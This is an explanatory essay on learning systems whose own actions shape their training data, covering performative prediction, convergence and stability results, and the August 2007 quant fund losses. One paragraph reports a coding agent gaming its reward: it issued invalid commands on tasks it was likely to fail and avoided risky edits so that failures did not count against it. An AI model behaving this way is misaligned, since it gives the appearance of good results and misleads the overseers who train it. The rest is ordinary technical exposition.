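# Learning agents whose own actions change the data they learn from

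## How a system comes to learn from its own effects

Some automated systems keep learning after deployment, and part of the data they learn from comes from their own actions. Trading programs, pricing software, recommendation systems and chatbots can all learn this way.

Suppose that a program buys a share whenever a certain signal appears in recent prices. The share stands at $10.00. The signal appears, the program buys 1,000 shares, and the last of them cost $10.05. The log now holds a buy signal followed by a rise of half a per cent, which looks like evidence that the signal works. A program that adjusts itself to its log will give the signal more weight and place a bigger order next time, and the bigger order will move the price further. Nothing in the log separates the rise that the signal predicted from the rise that the purchase caused. (The profit is doubtful too, since selling 1,000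 shares will push the price back down.)

Such a program is an *online learner*, a system that keeps updating its behaviour from data that arrive while it is in use. The market around it is a *reflexive environment*, a setting in which acting on a prediction or strategy changes the outcomes observed later. Together they form a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's output changes its later input. Online learning and reflexivity can also occur separately. A rain forecasting system that updates every day learns online, but its forecasts do not affect the weather. A fixed trading rule can move the prices it later takes as input, but it does not learn from them.

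### Three ways in which a deployed agent adapts

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep adjusting them while the system is in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this almost continuously with its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns the programmer's response into a reward. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model maximises its reward by showing only suggestions with at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The method needs data from the version it is updating, so the feedback loop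 is part of the design. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, but it also collects no data on how programmers would respond to the suggestions it has stopped making.

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways this went wrong. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures did not count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. Staff noticed the effect on editing rates through monitoring and changed the reward.

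More commonly, a firm collects logs for a while and then trains a new version on them. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), an essay on industrial practice, puts the interval at hours to weeks. The essay argues that slower updates do not weaken the loop, because the longer one version stays in service, the more of the next training set it shapes. *REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) studies a current case, in which bond dealers retrain their pricing models on the trades their own prices attracted.

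An agent can also adapt without changing its weights, by storing notes and records of past attempts and reading them back into its context, the text a language model works from. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents use such stores because a fact inside the weights is hard to find, hard to delete and expensive to change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the source of something learned is much harder to trace once training has spread it across the weights. External memory costs more per query, but people can inspect it and in principle reverse it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026).

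Despite that advantage, an operator who replaces a misbehaving model but keeps its memory may also keep the misbehaviour. In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), stores of experience remained useful when the researchers moved them from one model to another, in both directions. For the trader above, a note in a file reading "this signal works" is as misleading as a changed weight. The two methods can also be combined. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares updates to context and to weights, and finds that further training can refine how an agent uses its stored experience.

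### Loops that grow and loops that shrink

A loop is *self-reinforcing* if deviations grow as they go round it, and *self-correcting* if they shrink. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each. In the self-reinforcing case, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently. Visitors click on it partly because it is prominent, and the clicks raise the next prediction. In the self-correcting case, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear. Drivers switch to it and the road fills, so the next forecast sends fewer drivers there.

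A feedback loop corrects itself only if it pushes against each deviation without pushing too hard. If too many drivers follow a traffic forecast, the clear road jams and the next forecast sends them all back. These swings can widen each time, even though every step pushes against the one before. For models that firms retrain repeatedly, there is an exact condition for when the loop corrects itself.

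### Orders, prices and values

The five cents in the opening example came from the *order book*, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose 300 shares were on offer at $10.00, 500 at $10.02 and a larger lot at $10.05. The program bought the first two lots and 200 shares of the third, at an average of $10.02. The log values all 1,000 shares at the last price, $10.05, and so shows a gain of $30.

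*Price impact* is the change in price that a trader's own order causes. Some digital-asset markets set prices with a formula instead of an order book, so traders can calculate the impact exactly. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) analyses a pool that holds x units of an asset and y units of money, quotes the price y/x, and keeps the product of x and y constant. If a buyer adds 1% to the money, the amount of the asset must fall to 1/1.01 of its previous level to keep the product constant. This multiplies the price by 1.01², a rise of about 2%.

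A *market maker* is a trader who quotes a price to buy and a higher price to sell, and earns the difference, called the spread. Market makers steady prices by trading against the majority when most others want to buy or most want to sell. In Aldridge's model, the market makers all leave at once when the amount of money following a trend passes a threshold, and they return only after that amount has fallen well below the threshold.

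*Adverse selection* is the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept an offer when its price is wrong in their favour. A bond dealer who narrows the spread wins more business, but a growing share of it comes from customers who know that the price is about to move. In Nagarajan and Ashok's model, the dealer's software wrongly treats the amount of informed trading as fixed each time it is retrained, although the dealer's last quote helped to set that amount. After a period of wide spreads, few informed customers remain, so the software narrows the spread. The informed customers then return, and the software widens the spread again.

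*Leverage* is using borrowed money to hold a larger position. If a trader buys $100 of shares with $10 of savings and $90 of debt, a 5% fall in the share price wipes out half the savings. The lender then asks for more collateral, and the trader sells shares to raise it, which lowers the price for everyone else who borrowed to buy them. *Fundamental value* is what an asset is worth based on its expected payments, regardless of what others will pay for it. It is a standard for judging whether a price is wrong, though nobody observes it directly.

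Price impact makes it possible to write a market loop in one line. In Aldridge's simplest case the return in each period is

r(t) = β · D(t−1) + news,

where D(t−1) is +1 if the last move was up and −1 if it was down. A positive β means that trend-followers dominate, a negative β that most traders bet against the last move. Suppose β is as large as the typical size of the news. With trend-followers, a fall leads to another fall 84% of the time, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. With their opponents the chance is 16% and the average run 1.2 periods. Yet the two markets have exactly the same volatility, because half of all periods follow a rise and half follow a fall, and changing the sign of β only swaps the halves. Trading volume is the same too.

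A supervisor who watches volatility and volume thus cannot tell a self-reinforcing market from a self-correcting one. Counting how often a move repeats the direction of the last one can distinguish them, but slowly. If β is a tenth of the size of the news, Aldridge's bound guarantees 95% reliability only after about 2,700 observations. The model also assumes that news in one period is unrelated to news in the next, and the count would be misleading where that assumption fails.

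### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists encountered this problem before anyone had built a learning machine. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

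When growers of a crop expect a high price, they plant more, which lowers the price. A forecast of $10 might lead to a large harvest and a price of $7, while a forecast of $6 might lead to a small harvest and a price of $9. A forecast of $8 may produce a price of $8. The price that follows a forecast of P can be written R(P). If prices must lie between zero and some maximum, R(P) cannot be below P when P is zero, or above P when P is the maximum. So if R is continuous, R(P) must equal P for at least one forecast in that range. Herbert Simon made the same argument for election forecasts in 1954.

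The proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is much harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R in full, including how far the growers believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases at least one exists. An online learner has less information than the forecaster in the proof, because it has only the outcomes of its past forecasts.

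In Palacio-Vera's model, when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a prediction that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. A series of accurate forecasts in such a setting is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood the situation.

The investor George Soros based an account of financial markets on this circularity in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014). In his account, thinking has a cognitive function, to understand the world, and a manipulative function, to change it. When both operate at once, the facts no longer provide an independent test of a belief, since the belief may have produced them. Prices can even change fundamental value. A company with overpriced shares, for example, can issue more of them and improve its earnings per share, at least for a while. In a property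 boom, easy credit raises house prices, and the higher prices make the loans look safe to lenders who assume that a house's value does not depend on how easily people can borrow. The lenders then relax their standards further.

Soros's account describes such episodes better than it measures them, and he concedes that much depends on whether anyone can model the loops properly. It also applies only to "thinking participants", and he asks whether a computerised trading program is one but does not quite settle the question. The loop itself does not seem to require thought. Grunberg cites the philosopher A. Grünbaum, who gave as an example of a reflexive prediction a fire-control system, machinery that aims guns and obeys only natural laws.

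### Why machine learning left the loop out

Little of this reached the people who developed machine learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe. The standard formulation starts from a distribution D, the source of all the examples that a model will ever meet. Training looks for the weights θ with the smallest average error,

Risk(θ, D) = the expected value of ℓ(θ; z) for examples z drawn from D,

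where ℓ measures the error on one example. D does not depend on θ. For software that reads handwriting this is fair enough, because the shape of a digit does not change with what the software makes of it. The assumption also makes testing simple: a developer holds back some of the examples and counts the mistakes on them. But if putting the model to use changes D, the examples held back describe the world as it was before.

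Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return. A patient rated high-risk gets extra care, and the care works, so the patient stays at home. The records now show a high-risk patient who did not come back. A model trained on these records may learn to rate similar patients as safe, and they would then lose the care that kept them well. This effect is hard to distinguish from an outside change, such as an ageing population, using the data alone. It can also occur without anyone gaming the system. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stress that drivers who follow a navigation service's advice change the traffic, just as borrowers who dress up their finances for a credit model change the data on loans.

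### Fixed rules and rules that change

A learning system changes its rule in response to data it has influenced, while a system with a fixed rule can use such data without changing the rule. The trend-followers in Aldridge's equation have a fixed rule, so they always buy after a rise and sell after a fall. The feedback loop may do great damage, but because the rule is fixed, an engineer can work out in advance what it will do in a given market.

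Aldridge then lets other traders choose their strategies based on profit. Betting against the herd is never profitable, but trading ahead of its predictable orders can be. Under a broad class of learning methods, either all of these traders end up trading with the herd or none do, depending on where they started. If all do, the runs of falling prices grow longer. Learning can also have the opposite effect. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in finance, notes that a successful strategy attracts imitators, who may make it unprofitable. In both cases the strength of the feedback depends on past results, so no one can determine it from the program at launch alone.

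One can tell a learner from a fixed rule by giving the system today's inputs without its history of results. A fixed rule acts as it would have anyway, while a learner reverts to its first-day behaviour. By this test, an agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes is a learner. The distinction is less clear when people make the revisions. If a firm studies the profits of a fixed program and retunes it every quarter, the firm and the program together form a learner, although the program alone is not one.

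## Repeated retraining: when the loop settles and when it does not

Whether repeated retraining settles depends on how much the data change when the model changes, and how much the retrained model then changes in response. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) expressed this as a condition that one can check with arithmetic. They call a prediction made in a reflexive environment *performative*.

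Their framework starts from the *distribution map*, a rule D(θ) that gives the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Putting this map in place of the fixed D of standard machine learning gives the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

where θ is both the model under test and the cause of the data. Ordinary retraining ignores θ's role as a cause. It treats the data that the current model produced as fixed, and picks the best fit to them:

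next θ = the θ′ that minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce. In the basic version, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment has no memory and reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed.

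### A program that ignores its own price impact

Suppose that a program buys q units of an asset each day, and that each unit returns

r = a − bq.

Here a = 10 is the return if the program stays out of the market, and b = 1 is its price impact, so each extra unit lowers the return on each of its units by 1. The payoff is qr − (c/2)q², where the second term is a penalty for the risk of large positions.

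The program has no term for b. After each day it takes the last return, r, as given and picks the order with the highest payoff at that return, q = r/c. In the framework's terms, q is the model, a − bq is the distribution map, and the loss is the negative of the payoff.

The table shows the orders of three such programs, all starting from q = 5.

| Round | c = 2, fits the last return | c = 0.8, fits the last return | c = 0.8, fits the average of all returns |
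|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| 5 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 5.55 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 7.25 | 5.55 |
| Stable order | 3.33 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

With c = 2, the orders swing around 3.33, and each swing is half the size of the one before. At an order of 3.33 the return is 6.67, and the best order for a return of 6.67 is 3.33, so the program stops changing. Its payoff there is 11.1. But when the order's effect on the price is included, the payoff is 10q − 2q², which peaks at 12.5 when q = 2.5.

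The program reaches an order of 2.5 in round 2, when the return is 7.5, but does not stay there. If the return stayed at 7.5, an order of 3.75 would pay 14.1, so the program raises its order to 3.75. The return then falls to 6.25 and the payoff to 9.4.

With c = 0.8 the penalty is weaker, so the program reacts more strongly to each return, and the swings grow by a quarter every round. By round 12 it is buying 12 units and the return is negative, so in round 13 it sells short (bets on a fall). A program with the same penalty that fits the average of all past returns sends the same first two orders but then settles, with an average return near 4.44. Its later overreactions are small because each new return moves the average less. The tenth, for example, moves it by only a tenth of the gap between that return and the previous average.

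### The condition for convergence

The general condition uses three quantities.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that sand must travel to turn a heap shaped like one distribution into a heap shaped like the other. In symbols, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.

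The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a data point moves by one unit.

The *strong convexity* γ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature. Whatever the data, the loss must rise from its lowest point at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss at the old best fit changes by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the new best fit lies within εβ/γ of the old one. If the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most ρᵏ times the starting distance.

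For the trading program, ε is the price impact b, β is 1 and γ is c, so ρ = b/c. That gives 0.5 for c = 2 and 1.25 for c = 0.8, exactly the factors in the table. (This uses the version of the theorem in the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. In the 2020 paper β also covers changes in the slope as θ moves, which would put the ratio for c = 2 at 1 and leave that case without a guarantee.)

Convergence can be slow when ρ is just below 1. Seven rounds reduce the error to under 1% of its starting value when ρ is 0.5, but this can take about 460 rounds when ρ is 0.99.

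A ratio above 1 does not always mean that retraining fails, since ε, β and γ describe the worst case. But Perdomo and colleagues show that every part of the condition is needed, by constructing a case for each part in which retraining fails without it. The need for curvature is the most surprising. In the trading example, curvature disappears if the program has no penalty (c = 0). Suppose also that a is zero and the position is limited to one unit either way. If the program holds one unit, the asset's return is slightly negative, so retraining moves it to a short position of one unit. The return is then slightly positive, so retraining moves it back. The program keeps switching forever, however small its price impact is.

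### Stable models and good models

An operator can check stability with data from one deployment by retraining on those data and seeing whether the same model comes back. Optimality is much harder to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because it requires comparing the result with what every other model would have produced. At q = 3.33, none of the trading program's observations count against its order. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

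The difference can be much larger than 11.1 against 12.5. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model can be the worst model available. Their example amounts to the trading program with the sign of the price impact reversed. If buying raises the return, so that r = 1.5q, and c = 2, then the ratio ρ is 0.75 and retraining converges. At q = 4 the return is 6. With that return, an order of 3 would pay 9 and an order of 4 pays 8, so the program cuts its order to 3. The return then drops to 4.5, and the payoff is also 4.5. Each retraining raises the payoff predicted from the current data but lowers the true payoff, and both the position and the true payoff shrink toward zero. The true payoff is 0.5q², so any nonzero position, long or short, would earn more than the stable position of zero.

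Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. But the bound depends on how steeply the loss changes with the data, and in Miller and colleagues' example it is too large to rule anything out.

A better approach is to estimate the program's own influence. In the table's first column, an order of 5 came with a return of 5 and an order of 2.5 with a return of 7.5, so each extra unit ordered lowered the return by b = 1. If the program adds b to its penalty and chooses q = r/(b + c), its stable order becomes 2.5, the true optimum. The same correction also stops the growing swings at c = 0.8, because the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.56. Miller and colleagues recommend this general approach of first modelling the distribution map and then optimising against it. The program's influence would be much harder to estimate in a real market, where returns move for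 many other reasons. The program would have to vary its orders deliberately, because a test on recorded returns cannot show how returns respond to an order.

An optimal model may not be desirable. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. If heads has a 70% chance under a neutral forecast of 50%, and each further point of forecast adds a fifth of a point, then a forecast of 75% comes true exactly and is stable. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though heads comes up only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

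A platform can lower its error by understanding its users' tastes, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by pushing those tastes towards something easier to predict, which they call *steering*. Performative risk counts a reduction in error the same either way.

### When no single model is stable

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model. A model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. For example, a school might predict whether a pupil will graduate and give extra help whenever the prediction falls below a cutoff, where the pupil graduates only with that help.

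If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining moves the prediction back to 0. This cycle repeats forever, with the largest possible error every time. The optimal prediction is one half, with an error of 0.25, but it is not stable because it produces an outcome of 0, and retraining then moves the prediction to 0.

The problem is the cutoff, where a tiny change in θ produces a large change in the outcome, so no finite ε bounds the response. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real example from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for extra help.

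Without jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, however strong the feedback, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A fast method for finding stable models could also be used to find Nash equilibria quickly.

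The core of the argument is short. Choose a loss for which the best fit to a data point z is z itself, and suppose that deploying a model x produces the data point g(x). Retraining then replaces x with g(x), so a stable model is a point where g(x) = x. Now take any continuous map T whose fixed point is hard to find, and set

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

The maps g and T have the same fixed points. If λ is small, g moves each point only slightly, and ρ is barely above 1. But x must then be very nearly a fixed point of g to be even roughly a fixed point of T. So the closer ρ is to 1, the more accurate the answer must be before the problem becomes hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when the loss is a squared error and the data depend linearly on the model.

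This result concerns the worst case in models with many parameters. The trading program has only one, and a line of algebra gives its stable order at c = 0.8, where ρ is 1.25. But the result does rule out a general fix for retraining, so an operator whose large model keeps swinging cannot count on a cleverer search to find the stable version quickly.

### Mixtures of models and regret

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by changing what counts as a solution. They let the operator keep several models and pick one at random for each case. Such a *mixture* is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

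Their method of finding one uses *regret*, a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks towards zero for every possible sequence of losses. In the school example, retraining on the latest outcome is not a no-regret algorithm. It loses 1 in every round, while always predicting one half would have lost 0.25 a round on the same outcomes, so its regret grows by 0.75 a round.

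Fitting all past outcomes does much better. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and they approach 1/2. This rule is called *follow-the-leader* because it always plays whatever would have done best so far. It is also the rule in the last column of the trading table, and it is a no-regret algorithm for losses with enough curvature.

Farina and Perdomo prove that running any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and giving each of the T models equal weight produces a mixture that is stable to within Regret/T, for any distribution map.

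1. Pick any rival model θ*. The mixture's disadvantage against it is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected loss of that round's model minus the expected loss of θ*, both on the data that the round's model produces.
2. Replace each expected loss with the loss on the data point that actually arrived. Each replacement introduces an error, but the algorithm chose its model before the data point arrived, so the error has an average of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. The errors therefore cancel in expectation.
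3. What remains is the algorithm's actual total loss minus that of θ*, divided by T. By the definition of regret this is at most Regret/T.

The proof assumes bounded losses but nothing about how people or markets respond. It works because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss, and an environment that reacts to the model can be no harder for the learner than that opponent.

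This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns single models. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, but simple no-regret play leads to looser equilibria in which the players' choices may be correlated.

Stable mixtures can also be shown to exist with a proof that involves no learning. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) imagine a game in which one player picks a mixture and the other picks a rival model to beat it. If the rival player has to move first, the mixture player can deploy the same model and tie. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't change the value of the game when losses are convex. So for any positive margin, however small, there is a mixture that no rival model can beat by more than that margin.

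That paper focuses mainly on reducing the number of deployments needed. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss, a tenfold improvement in stability takes about a hundred times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's new method uses each deployment to rule out a large part of the remaining candidates, and calculates the weights of the mixture afterwards. With this method, a tenfold improvement takes only a fixed number of extra deployments, roughly proportional to the number of parameters. When ρ is at most 1, the operator can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average.

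The theorem depends on convexity. Farina and Perdomo construct a bounded, non-convex loss for which some single model always beats the mixture by at least 0.25. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not directly cover the chatbots and coding assistants that firms now retrain on their users' responses.

### When the world also changes by itself

Returns also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both causes into one formula. In round t the data come from

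(1 − α)D(θ) + αP,

where P is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α is its share of the data. Both P and α may change from round to round.

If α stays the same, each retraining multiplies the error by (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ, so outside data weaken the feedback. Suppose the trading program with c = 0.8 draws 40% of its returns from a market too large for it to move, so α = 0.4. The factor falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and retraining on the latest data now settles.

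But if the outside market moves, the stable order moves too, and the program is always one step behind it. Lee and Zrnic call the total distance the stable model moves over time the path length. They show that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model, grows at most in proportion to that length.

One experiment tested this on credit records of 30,000 people, using a formula to simulate how applicants adjust their finances to score better on a lender's model. A larger share of outside data reduced the lender's extra loss when that data stayed fixed, but increased it when that data jumped at random each round. Because the applicants' reactions were simulated, the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show how strongly real borrowers react.

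The framework also covers only data that depend on the current model alone, whereas markets and audiences are affected by past models too. Farina and Perdomo's regret argument still works if the data depend on every model so far, but the comparison becomes less informative. The rival model is evaluated on the data that were actually observed, and those data might have been quite different if the rival had been deployed from the beginning.

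### What a stable model may still do

A loop can be stable even after it has grown as far as it can. Suppose that the trading program's purchases raise its return strongly, with r = 3q and c = 2, and that it may hold at most 10 units. From any small purchase, it increases its order by half each round until it reaches the limit. At 10 units the return is 30, which would justify an order of 15, so the program stays at 10, and that order is performatively stable. No-regret algorithms prevent endless revision of the model but don't rule out this kind of growth, although Farina and Perdomo describe them as preventing runaway loops.

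A stable model can also lose money. If the original program with c = 2 had fixed costs of 12 a day, it would lose 0.9 a day at the stable order and earn 0.5 at the optimal order. A no-regret guarantee also doesn't protect a learner from a counterparty who works out its update rule and feeds it misleading data.

A successful trial is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that affect both the sample they train on and the wider population. In the worst case, a model makes its predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. A navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco could face this problem when it releases the model to the whole Bay Area.

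The calculation leaves out harm to other people unless someone includes it in the loss. The trading program's payoff, for example, omits what its price impact costs everyone else in the market. At its stable order, the program moves the return by a third more than it would at its own optimum.

Learners that would each be stable alone can also become unstable together. When two copies of the program with c = 2 share a market, both receive a return of 10 minus their combined orders. If each buys 5, the return is 0, and both cut their orders to 0. The return is then 10, and both buy 5 again. They alternate like this forever, although either program alone would have settled within a few rounds. With a third copy, the swings grow. If the two programs moved only halfway towards their new orders each time, both would reach the stable order of 2.5 in the next round.

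Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, generalize this result to several learners who predict the same outcome. They prove that under certain conditions the group reaches a state that is both stable and optimal. If the learners update too aggressively, the group can become unstable and even mathematically chaotic.

Farina and Perdomo extend their regret result to this setting. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint choices forms a stable mixture, regardless of the number of learners. The guarantee covers each learner's average loss over the whole run but does not limit how far prices swing during it.

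## August 2007: similar trading strategies that lost money together

Trading strategies that work well alone can also fail together in real markets. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds (private investment funds for wealthy or institutional clients) had record losses. The press soon reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month.

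The funds were *quantitative*, meaning that they used computer models to choose shares, and most were *market-neutral*. A market-neutral fund buys shares that its model ranks highly and sells short an equal value of shares that it ranks poorly, so the gains and losses from a move in the whole market should roughly cancel out. On 7 and 8 August the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose, and no other kind of hedge fund reported major losses. A market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move, would not have been triggered. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

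### A simulated fund

Hedge funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind and looked at how it would have fared. The strategy is *contrarian*: each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the position in each one is

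−(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday).

Suppose three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday. The strategy sells the first short, takes no position in the second and buys the third. If the first falls and the third rises today, it gains on both. The strategy acts like a market maker, since it buys what others have been selling. It loses money when the selling continues for days, which can happen when a large fund is closing its positions.

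The table shows the strategy's returns at two levels of leverage. Khandani and Lo measure leverage by adding the long and short positions and dividing by the fund's own capital, so a fund with $4 long and $4 short for each $1 of capital has a leverage of 8.

| August 2007 | Leverage of 2 | Leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
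| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

At a leverage of 2, the standard deviation of the strategy's daily return in 2006 was 0.52%. By that measure, the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations.

Khandani and Lo infer that somebody quickly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios on 7 and 8 August, and that other funds then cut their own positions in response. Their main evidence is the rebound, because prices recover once a rushed sale ends but would not have recovered if the shares had lost value for some lasting reason. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies, where large quantitative funds would be most active because shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and the strategy earned little on the largest.

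The first seller may have sold shares because of losses on American mortgage debt, which had fallen a great deal in value in July. A fund or bank that held both could raise cash fastest by selling its shares. Month-end valuations take several business days, so managers may not have seen the full July losses until the second week of August.

A strategy can fail in this way whether or not its signal is sound. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and selling short every share with an even one. If one large fund abandons it quickly, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered shares rise, and everyone else who follows the strategy loses money.

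### Lower returns and more borrowing

By 2007 the contrarian strategy had been growing less profitable for years. Khandani and Lo calculated its average daily return at a leverage of 2, and then the leverage a fund would have needed to match its 1998 return.

| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
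| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 |

In 1995 the daily return had been 1.38%. These figures leave out trading costs, so no fund could have earned them in full, but managers had noticed the same decline in their own results.

Meanwhile, the average assets of hedge funds of this broad type in one commercial database rose from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, and their total assets passed $160 billion. When more traders buy the shares that fell yesterday, those shares recover sooner and each trader earns less. A fund whose clients expected the old returns could still deliver them by borrowing more, but this put even more money into the same positions.

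The decline probably had other causes besides this loop. Share prices had begun to move in steps of one cent instead of 12.5 cents, which hurt anyone who earned money as a market maker, and the stock market had become calmer. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

The funds may have produced some of that calm themselves, because buying losers and selling winners dampens price movements. Khandani and Lo point out that fund managers then used the low volatility to justify more leverage. The managers estimated risk from a period when the funds' own trading may have made the market look safer, and when there had been no mass sale of these positions.

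Each firm and its models together adapted to returns and volatility that the funds' trading had changed. The models were not autonomous learners, because people re-estimated them, and managers and lenders decided how much the funds could borrow. The simulated strategy does not learn, since its formula is the same in 2007 as in 1995.

### How a 2% loss grows

Borrowing also created a much faster loop. A fund with assets of 800, of which 100 is equity and 700 is debt, has a leverage of 8. If the assets lose 2%, they fall to 784 while the debt stays at 700, so equity falls by 16% to 84 and leverage rises to 9.3. To return to a leverage of 8, the fund can hold only 8 × 84 = 672, so it has to sell 112, about 14% of its positions. A market-neutral fund with 400 long and 400 short would have to cut even more, 128, because its short positions grow when the shares it sold short rise. The simulated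 fund with a leverage of 8 also lost 16% of its equity on 7 and 8 August combined.

Suppose many funds hold the same shares and all sell 14% of their positions, pushing prices down another 1%. The fund loses 6.7 of its remaining 672 and has to sell another 47. If later sales move prices in the same proportion, each round is about half the size of the one before, and the fund's equity ends near 71, with the forced selling having nearly doubled the original loss.

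If the first round of selling had lowered prices by 2% instead of 1%, the second round would have been as bad as the first, and the loop would not have died out. For a small fall in prices of d, a fund with leverage L has to sell a share of its positions equal to roughly

(L − 1) × d.

After a 1% fall, a fund with a leverage of 8 has to sell about 7% of its positions, but a fund with a leverage of 2 has to sell only 1%. The extra leverage that made up for falling returns therefore meant that the same shock forced funds to sell about seven times as large a share of their positions.

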